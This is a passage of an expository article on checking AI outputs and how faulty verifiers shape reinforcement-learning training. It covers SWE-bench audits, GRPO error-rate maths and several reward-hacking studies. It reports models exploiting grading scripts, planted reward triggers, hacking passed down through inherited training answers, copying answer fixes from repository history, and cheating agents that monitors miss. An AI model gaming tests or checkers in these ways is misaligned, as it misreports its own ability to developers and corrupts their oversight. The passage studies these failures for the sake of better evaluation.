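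Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only the mistakes found by the next day, so it isn't an error rate. Independent checks have covered little of the collection so far. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification. Lean coverage may therefore be much lower than 42% in some fields, although Buzzard counted manuscripts and the 42% refers to main results.

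Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about those without a Lean proof, which may be slow to check. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If a manuscript like that has no Lean proof, neither a person nor a program can readily check whether it is right.

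Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That seems sensible, since it would have spared reviewers the most laborious part of reviewing. OpenAI has been more cautious with a later result about Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

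### Exact answers and the rules of a game

When a problem has a single known answer, the checker only has to compare the model's final answer with the key. A pass shows that the two match, but not that the reasoning was sound or that the key is correct. Lambert's program for checking the sum of the primes below 20 would pass a model that reached the correct answer, 77, by counting 9 as a prime and leaving out 2 and 7.

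What a check leaves out matters more when people care how a system reached its answer. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five of the correct verdicts relied on an investigation explicitly prohibited in the case, which a check of the verdict alone would have missed.

Checking the result of a game leaves less room for error because the rules define who won. A chess program can determine whether each move is legal and whether the final position is checkmate. But a win doesn't show that every move was good, because a weak opponent may have missed the mistakes. It is also weak evidence of ability outside the game. A developer who wants a model to negotiate well would have to decide which rules and scores represent a good negotiation, and a program could apply them perfectly without measuring what the developer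 wanted.

### Unit tests and maintainers

The tests for the booking page are unit tests, which run a piece of code on a few chosen inputs. A developer might test 20 combinations of arrival date and length of stay, but 365 arrival dates and stays of 1 to 30 nights give 10,950 combinations in a single year, not counting discounts or cancellations. A fix that passes is right in those 20 cases and probably in many similar ones, but it may still be wrong in others, and the code may be hard to maintain.

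SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability, applies this method to 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of an issue, then edits the code. One set of hidden tests checks that the change resolves the issue, and another checks that it hasn't broken existing features.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of how well these verdicts match those of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The four reviewed 296 patches (code changes) written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 of the benchmark's problems. They accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason, without knowing whether a person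 or a model had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many rejections seem to have been about final details. To account for these rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

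On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so some of that difference may reflect one person's standards.

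Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons:

- the patch didn't fix the problem or contained bugs;
- it broke other code;
- the code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

In the first two cases, the tests missed something they were supposed to catch. The third concerns quality, which the tests were never designed to measure. The mix of these cases changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but maintainers also found more cases in which its patches passed the tests without fixing the problem. Many more of Claude 4 Opus's patches passed the tests than 3.7 Sonnet's, but maintainers accepted few more of them because of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

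Maintainers' objections to minor details don't explain the whole gap between automated scores and maintainers' judgements. When METR counted a test-passing patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the adjusted scores were still roughly half the automated ones.

In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 such patches, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected valid work. METR didn't choose the patches at random, and even one such case in a random sample of 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 19%. The figure also measures how often failed work was good, whereas a false negative rate usually means the share of good work that fails.

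METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and could not respond to comments, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the quality problems. Other conditions could have shifted the results in either direction. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different today.

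It is unclear whether the gap was growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study provides much stronger evidence that passing tests overstated these models' usefulness than that the gap was growing.

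### Errors in the tests

METR's study started from patches that passed, so it was well suited to finding tests that accept bad work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit better suited to finding tests that reject good work, because it covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

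In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

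The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark if all the others were sound. That is still more than the research group Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*. It's also surprisingly high given that three developers had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024, which is why it is called "Verified". Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

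These faults matter most at high scores. If the 82 problems were impossible to pass fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was already 80.9%, so a developer working on the remaining failures would largely have been trying to satisfy faulty tests.

OpenAI initially recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead, a Scale AI benchmark whose public part has 731 longer coding tasks. It later audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about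 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. AI-assisted audits may therefore miss some of the faults that make models seem more capable than they are. The engineers didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the estimate leaves out any faults there.

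The high scores on Pro are suspicious. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It may have passed some because their tests were lenient and others by guessing unstated requirements.

OpenAI would like experienced developers to write new benchmarks for testing models, since tests from open-source projects were meant to check one particular change. Scale AI prefers to repair existing benchmarks. In September 2026 Scale Labs announced SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it describes as cleaner and harder to game, though it accepts that benchmarks built from public coding issues have limitations. Only another audit could show how many of the faults V2 has removed.

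### Scripts that inspect a computer

Some models operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, for instance to change the formatting of a document. A script can check such a task by inspecting the computer afterwards. It might open the saved document, collect the colour of every piece of text and return 1 if the only colour it finds is the requested one. A model that deleted every page but one could still pass, because the script checks the colour of the text in the file but not whether any text is missing.

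Writing these scripts by hand is slow. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write tasks along with the scripts to check them, for about $1 per accepted task. Other models reviewed each script and tested it on a real desktop. In total, 94.5% of the scripts ran properly, but a script can run without errors and still give the wrong verdict, so the researchers asked experts to examine 160 attempts, ten from each of 16 types of software. The scripts' verdicts matched the experts' on 82.5% of them.

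The error counts are less clearly reassuring. The error rates and J in this table are calculated from the counts that Lv and colleagues report.

| | Attempts | Successful, according to experts | Agreement | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday software (OSWorld) | 100 | 82 | 78% | 84% | 50% (9 of 18) | 0.34 |
| Scientific software (ScienceBoard) | 60 | 35 | 90% | 89% | 8% (2 of 25) | 0.81 |
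| All | 160 | 117 | 82.5% | 85% | 26% (11 of 43) | 0.60 |

For everyday software, the scripts passed half of the attempts that experts considered failures. There were only 18 such attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 74%. The scripts agreed with the experts 78% of the time, which looks high mainly because most attempts were successful. A script that passed everything would have agreed with the experts 82% of the time.

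The scripts did much better on scientific software. Perhaps the results of such tasks are easier to state exactly, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Overall, the scripts made 17 false negatives and 11 false positives. In four of the ten tasks that involved the operating system, they rejected attempts that experts considered successful.

### Remembered and copied answers

Even a correct solution may be weak evidence of a model's ability if the answer was in its training data. The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their original fixes are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included, from memory, the approximate version of the software that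 had introduced the setting.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark over 15 rounds to see how common this was. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the original fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a separate model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

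A model can also look up the answer during the test. Software projects keep a history of every change, and the copy the model works on may include the later fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes removing this history and blocking access to GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. Epoch AI takes similar precautions with SWE-bench Verified. Unit tests cannot detect this copying, because a copied fix gets the same result as an original one.

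If the copying is discovered afterwards, a person has to decide how to count it. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but copied the answer in ten of those 60. Its score is 60% if the ten count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and about 56% (50 out of 90) if the evaluator drops them. Counting them as failures is reasonable if the rules prohibited copying, but it may underestimate what the model could have done without the answers. Dropping them assumes that the model would have done as well on those ten tasks as on the others, but it may have copied because they were hard. The evaluator could run the ten tasks again with the history removed, but the Center for AI Safety warns that more powerful models may find ways around its precautions.

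## What a faulty checker does to training

The damage from training on a faulty checker's verdicts ranges from slightly slower progress to a model that gets almost everything wrong. It depends more on whether the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the checker passes than on how many verdicts are wrong.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO is the group-comparison method that most RLVR training uses. When three of the eight candidate fixes for the hotel booking page pass the tests, the rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. The algorithm uses these to give each fix an advantage:

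A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each fix that passed has an advantage of about 1.29, and each fix that failed has one of about −0.77. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the algorithm makes a fix more or less likely. Most versions of the algorithm limit how much a single update can change the model, and some add the KL penalty that RLHF uses.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare passes more weight. If only one of the eight fixes passes, its advantage is 2.65, about twice as large as when three pass. On a hard request, where right answers are rare, training can therefore reinforce a single false positive very strongly.

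### How the error rates set the speed and direction

Rad and colleagues worked out what repeated steps of this kind do when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose that the model answers a request wrongly with probability p. The checker passes right answers at the rate TPR and wrong ones at the rate FPR, so the share of all answers that pass is

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − J × p

where J is Youden's index, TPR minus FPR. Each reward is either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantage of a right answer is (TPR − q)/σ, which equals Jp/σ. For a wrong answer it is (FPR − q)/σ, or −J(1 − p)/σ. The difference between the two is J/σ.

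To get from advantages to a change in p, Rad and colleagues express the model's preference as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The average push on the log-odds is −p(1 − p) × J/σ, which is strongest when right and wrong answers are equally common. A small change in the log-odds then changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, the model drifts without improving on average, and if it is negative, the model gets worse.

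For example, if a checker has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and the model is wrong half the time, then J is 0.6, q is 0.6 and σ is 0.49, so J/σ is 1.22. For a perfect checker, J is 1 and σ is 0.5, so J/σ is 2. The model therefore learns about 61% as fast with the faulty checker as with a perfect one.

The ratio falls as the model improves. With the same checker, it is 49% when one answer in ten is wrong but 19% when one in a hundred is, because nearly all the answers are then right and the checker still fails a tenth of the right ones. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, but their formula implies a much longer delay near the end of training if the checker fails some right answers.

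The formula also assumes that the model sometimes gets the answer right, because if p is exactly 1, there are no right answers to reinforce. With a KL penalty, training instead settles where the reward's push balances the penalty's pull towards the starting model. A less accurate checker leaves more wrong answers at that point, however long training lasts.

### Testing the formula on code

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the tests' verdicts as correct, then flipped them at random at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight attempts per problem, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems at the first attempt.

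| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory closely. A J only slightly below zero was enough to destroy almost all of the model's ability. The experiment is weaker evidence for the other claim, that noise with a positive J affects how fast the model learns but not its final ability, because the runs with noisy checkers were still behind when they stopped. They may or may not have caught up with more training.

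The two checkers with a J of 0.3 also gave different results. Rad and colleagues link the difference to the late stages of training, but their theory predicts the opposite for those stages, because errors should disappear faster when the checker never fails a right answer. The early stages explain the difference better. If every problem were equally hard, their formula implies that a model that is right 12.8% of the time would learn about 2.3 times as fast from the checker that never passes wrong answers as from the other. That figure assumes very large groups. For groups of eight, the same reasoning gives about 1.25 times, which still matches the direction of the observed difference.

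Occasionally a model improves even when J is zero. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse under the same treatment. One explanation is that the benchmark was already in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another explanation is that the limit on each update favoured behaviour the model already had. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result is good reason to distrust any claim about faulty rewards that relies on one model family and an old benchmark.

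### A wrong answer that always passes

In the formula, every wrong answer to a request has the same chance of passing. Real checkers are rarely like that, because a test with a gap always passes the wrong answers that fall into it. An invented example, not from Rad and colleagues' paper, shows why this matters.

| Kind of answer | Share of the model's answers | Pass rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
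| Right | 40% | 90% | +0.78 |
| Wrong, in a way the checker always passes | 10% | 100% | +0.98 |
| Wrong in other ways | 50% | 10% | −0.82 |

This checker passes 25% of wrong answers overall, so J is 0.65 and the formula predicts steady improvement. But training reinforces each wrong answer that always passes more strongly than it reinforces each right answer. Accuracy may still rise at first, because right answers are more common and the other wrong answers are disappearing. Once those other wrong answers are nearly gone, almost every remaining wrong answer is one that always passes. The FPR is then close to 1 and J is about −0.1. The same formula now predicts decline, but a developer who measured J only at the start would not know this.

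The outcome depends on how the pass rates for right and wrong answers compare. If the checker passed the favoured kind of wrong answer 80% of the time instead of always, training would reinforce right answers more strongly than that kind of wrong answer, and J would stay positive.

J can also fall because the model's mistakes become harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a model judging answers without a key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The study compared different models and did not follow one through training, so it only suggests what might happen there.

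### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied checker errors that the model cannot exploit. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with a chosen probability, reversed every test result for the whole group of answers.

Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times the correct one. When e is 20%, 60% of the signal remains, and when e is 30%, 40% remains. The factor 1 − 2e is also the J of a checker that makes both kinds of error at rate e, so this calculation agrees with Rad and colleagues' result.

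With these errors, the model's average score late in training was within 1 point of the error-free run's at every error rate tested up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have found a safe threshold.

Some random errors do more harm than others. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on individual answers at a rate of 10%, the peak score was about 3 to 4 points lower than in the error-free run. The loss was smaller when they reversed all the verdicts in a group at the same rate, which leaves most groups untouched, whereas reversing individual verdicts distorts the comparison between answers within a group. They ran these settings only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

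The effect of checker errors also depends on the model. In another experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the verdicts were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verdicts were reversed for 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4 in that run and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

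Plesner and colleagues did not study blind spots, in which a checker makes the same mistake every time. A model can learn to produce whatever such a checker wrongly accepts.

### Systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted blind spots in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so they could always compare the checker's verdict with the right answer. They trained two base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, for 500 steps. The models started at about 16% and 21% correct.

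| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, correct after training | OLMo3-7B, correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
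| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker marked correct answers wrong, it did little lasting damage if the model could find another way to present them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual.

Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it was soon passing nearly everything, and without differences within the groups the models stopped improving. The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of what the models tended to write after them. A model that began with "Certainly" usually did the sum properly, while one that wrote "python" tended to produce something that looked like computer code, followed by an arbitrary number.

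Egashira and colleagues attribute such outcomes to how often the model already shows the rewarded habit and whether that habit usually accompanies right or wrong answers. They tested this by training a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Common phrases that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse, common phrases that accompanied right answers led to a plateau, and rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers mostly faded away. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same blind spot did not harm it.

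A checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the quality of the resulting models. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the checker that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. The narrower checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, probably because it rewarded them for consistently guessing too high or too low.

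They also tried making a blind spot unreliable. When the checker passed wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and training was close to normal. This broadly fits the invented example, since a wrong answer that passes half the time earns less reward on average than a right answer that always passes. But in the runs that collapsed, right answers and wrong answers containing "python" both always passed, so the models probably favoured the wrong ones because they were easier to produce. At first, an honest attempt at the sum was right only about a fifth of the time.

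Errors in the answer key cause a related problem even if the program that compares answers works perfectly. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error and argues that programmers can often fix errors in the comparison, while mistakes in large answer keys persist. According to *Checking the Checkers*, replacing correct keys with a model's own wrong answers lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were.

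### Training on real tests with gaps

Egashira and colleagues chose their checker's blind spots, so their results show what can happen but not how often it does. Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* instead used the mistakes that an existing test suite made. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

Zhang trained two groups of models from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 short Python tasks. One group earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. The other had to pass a separate suite of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 other tasks, using only the larger kind of suite.

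Models trained on the weak tests did almost as well as those trained on the strong tests, finishing 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap below 1.5 points, and the result meets that standard. During training, however, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the strong ones, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have overestimated the models.

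A small audit before training identified the tasks that would produce most of the false reward. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the starting model and recorded what share of those that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. This share had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of false reward during training. False positives made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on tasks that the audit flagged, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

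Failing the stronger tests did not always mean a program was wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 falsely rewarded programs and classed 47.57% as actually wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input the task did not allow or a time limit. Under an earlier version of the rules, before Zhang identified more of these cases, the share was 68.84%. This part of the analysis was exploratory and relied on one person's rulings, so it is less certain than the preregistered results.

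The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow during training. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although a moderate rise in one of them could easily have gone undetected. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without introducing new ones. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 of the really wrong programs differed from each other, so the model had not settled on one of them.

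This result is much milder than the collapse Egashira and colleagues reported, perhaps because of what the model could learn from each of the checker's mistakes. In their case, writing "python" earned a reward on every problem, whereas a wrong program that slips past three weak tests earns one on a single task. Correct programs also usually passed, so the model had little to gain from writing wrong ones.

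The experiment covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and a few hundred steps. Larger models might find weaknesses that these could not, and longer tasks offer more ways to pass without doing the work. Five runs per set were too few to detect a gap of half a point reliably. Zhang discloses that language models wrote and ran much of the code and drafted the paper, and that the human author made the final decisions. The main pattern also appeared in the two other model families, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70, but independent replication would still be useful.

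### Reward hacking and its wider effects

Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Egashira and colleagues' models did this with planted words, but it also happens with checkers that nobody sabotaged. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on a logic benchmark, one model took a shortcut on up to 74% of the hard problems. In tests of how 13 leading models used software tools, the models exploited the grading scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases. These rates come from very different tasks, so they can't be combined into a general rate of hacking.

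The consequences are worst when a model can interfere with the checker itself. In one such experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. Its early hacks failed and it stopped trying them, but it later tried again and succeeded. A developer who saw the early hacks stop could easily have concluded that the danger had passed. This pattern was most common when honest work rarely earned a reward.

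Models can also learn to hack from each other, because developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one. In an experiment with six models, 1.2% of these answers contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance then collapsed. Of eight models trained without the contaminated answers, two also learned to hack, but their performance levelled off.

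*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become broadly misaligned, meaning that its behaviour also conflicts with its developers' intentions outside the original task. Ordinary false positives may not have the same effect. Zhang points out that a wrong program written as an honest attempt lacks the cheating that seems to drive the broader misbehaviour, but the experiment did not test this.

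A model that rarely hacks may not have unlearned hacking. Zhang also cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which the hacking rate fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the ability to hack. The broader behaviour may need its own tests, because a pass rate on coding tasks measures little of it.

### What countermeasures have achieved

Repairing the checker is often the cheapest remedy. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the false reward, so a developer could start with those. *Checking the Checkers* describes an automated process that repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. In another case, better protection of the grading scripts cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without making the tasks harder for models to complete. Checking inherited training answers against a trustworthy verdict also helps. Removing those that only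 appeared to succeed eliminated the inherited hacking described above.

A more accurate checker does not always produce a much better model. One model-based checker was far more accurate than the usual program for comparing mathematical answers, yet training with it improved results by only 0.8 points. Another approach, which needs less computation, is to have a small model recheck answers that the program rejected. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. The small model recovers correct answers that the program wrongly rejected, but it could also accept wrong ones, at a rate that was not reported.

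If the error rates are known, the training algorithm can also correct for them. In an experiment with artificial formatting errors, this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, but gains were smaller with real checkers. The correction failed on answer keys that contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Those mistakes depend on the question, so an average rate doesn't describe them. Nobody has tested these corrections against false positives that a model can learn to exploit.

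Periodic verdicts from a trustworthy source can prevent the worst outcomes. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required it every second step, which would be expensive if the verdicts came from a human expert. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work.

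Researchers have also tried to detect hacking from a model's internal activity and reduce the reward for it. For Phi-4-mini, this lowered the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Defences can be limited to weaknesses that somebody has already found. After researchers trained a model judge to resist known tricks, none of its training runs collapsed from false positives, but a new search found other tricks that fooled it 8.75% to 31% of the time.

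Evidence on defences is limited. *Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The review recommends measuring the checker's false positives and false negatives on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the checker.

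## Why the results of general tasks are hard to validate

The safeguards against a faulty checker all rely on a better verdict from another source, such as a larger set of tests, a correct answer or an expert's opinion. For many of the tasks people give to AI systems, a better verdict is expensive, arrives years later or doesn't exist. More spending would help with only some of these tasks.

### When people want different things

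Suppose an editor has to choose between two drafts of a model's essay on why people travel. She gives draft A 8 out of 10 for argument and 4 for style, and draft B 5 for argument and 8 for style. If the two qualities count equally, B wins 6.5 to 6. If argument counts for 70%, A wins 6.8 to 5.9. She can't find the right weights by reading the drafts more closely.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in training. People often don't state their criteria when they make an open-ended request, and the quality of the result has several dimensions that are hard to combine into one reward.

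With more money, the magazine could hire more readers and learn more precisely how opinion divides, but neither that nor more time and better tools would show which side is right. The magazine can settle that only by choosing the weights itself, and its verdicts would then be valid for that magazine but not necessarily for any other.

Experts also disagree in fields with stricter standards. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. If each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, which is consistent with these figures, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance. The actual agreement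 of about 75% is not much better.

### Late results and missing comparisons

A hotel owner who asks a model for a plan to open a second hotel may need three years to find out whether the plan makes money. If a developer wanted to train a model on such results, each update would take three years, and paying for more hotels to test several plans at once wouldn't make the results arrive sooner. By then, the model that wrote the plan will probably be obsolete, and a recession may have affected the profits more than the plan did.

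The developer could use an early sign of success instead, such as bookings in the first month. But someone would have to check that early bookings predict profit, which means following some hotels for the full three years. A model trained on early bookings might also learn to recommend prices so low that the rooms fill up and the hotel loses money.

With policy advice, even waiting may not produce a verdict. Suppose a town follows a model's advice to tax hotel stays, and visitor numbers fall by 4% the next year. The effect of the advice is

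effect = visitors with the tax − visitors without the tax

and the town can observe only the number with the tax. If visitor numbers fell by 3% in similar towns without a tax, the tax may have cost the town about one percentage point, assuming that it would otherwise have followed the same trend.

With enough money, researchers can sometimes test a policy by experiment instead of relying on an assumption about what would have happened without it. They could choose at random which 20 of 40 towns introduce a tax, then compare the two groups. This would estimate the tax's average effect, but not its effect in any one town. A central bank can't run this kind of experiment on a national interest rate, because the rate applies to the whole country. Better statistical tools can improve the bank's estimate of what would have happened under a different rate, but nobody will ever observe that outcome.

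### Expert work and hidden errors

A company buying a competitor might ask a model to read the competitor's 400 contracts and list those that the other party could cancel after the sale. A lawyer can quickly check each contract on the list by reading the clause the model cites. But to check that the list is complete, she has to read the remaining contracts, which is the work she hoped to avoid. The GDPval experts could review a task in much less time than it took to do, but searching for omissions can take as long as redoing the task.

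The company can remove this obstacle by paying the lawyer to read everything, but then the model saves very little. An audit is cheaper but leaves some doubt. If she reads 60 of the 400 contracts, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes, the model could still have mishandled up to about 18 of the 400 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Better search tools would cut the reading further, if someone has measured how often they miss a relevant clause.

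A research paper is harder to check by sampling because one mistake can invalidate the whole paper. If a paper has 200 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct is 13%. If exactly one step is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 of them has a 10% chance of finding it. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

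More time and money would let reviewers check more steps. AI tools help too, but they still miss a lot. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) tested whether models could find cheating in 169 long records of AI agents doing machine learning research. The typical record contained 264 commands, one of which was a cheat, such as adding the test data to the training data. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands it found with the share of flagged commands that were cheats. The researchers had a model insert the cheats in 128 of the records, and these may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Every record contained a cheat, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would flag cheating in a record that has none.

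### Tasks that happen only once

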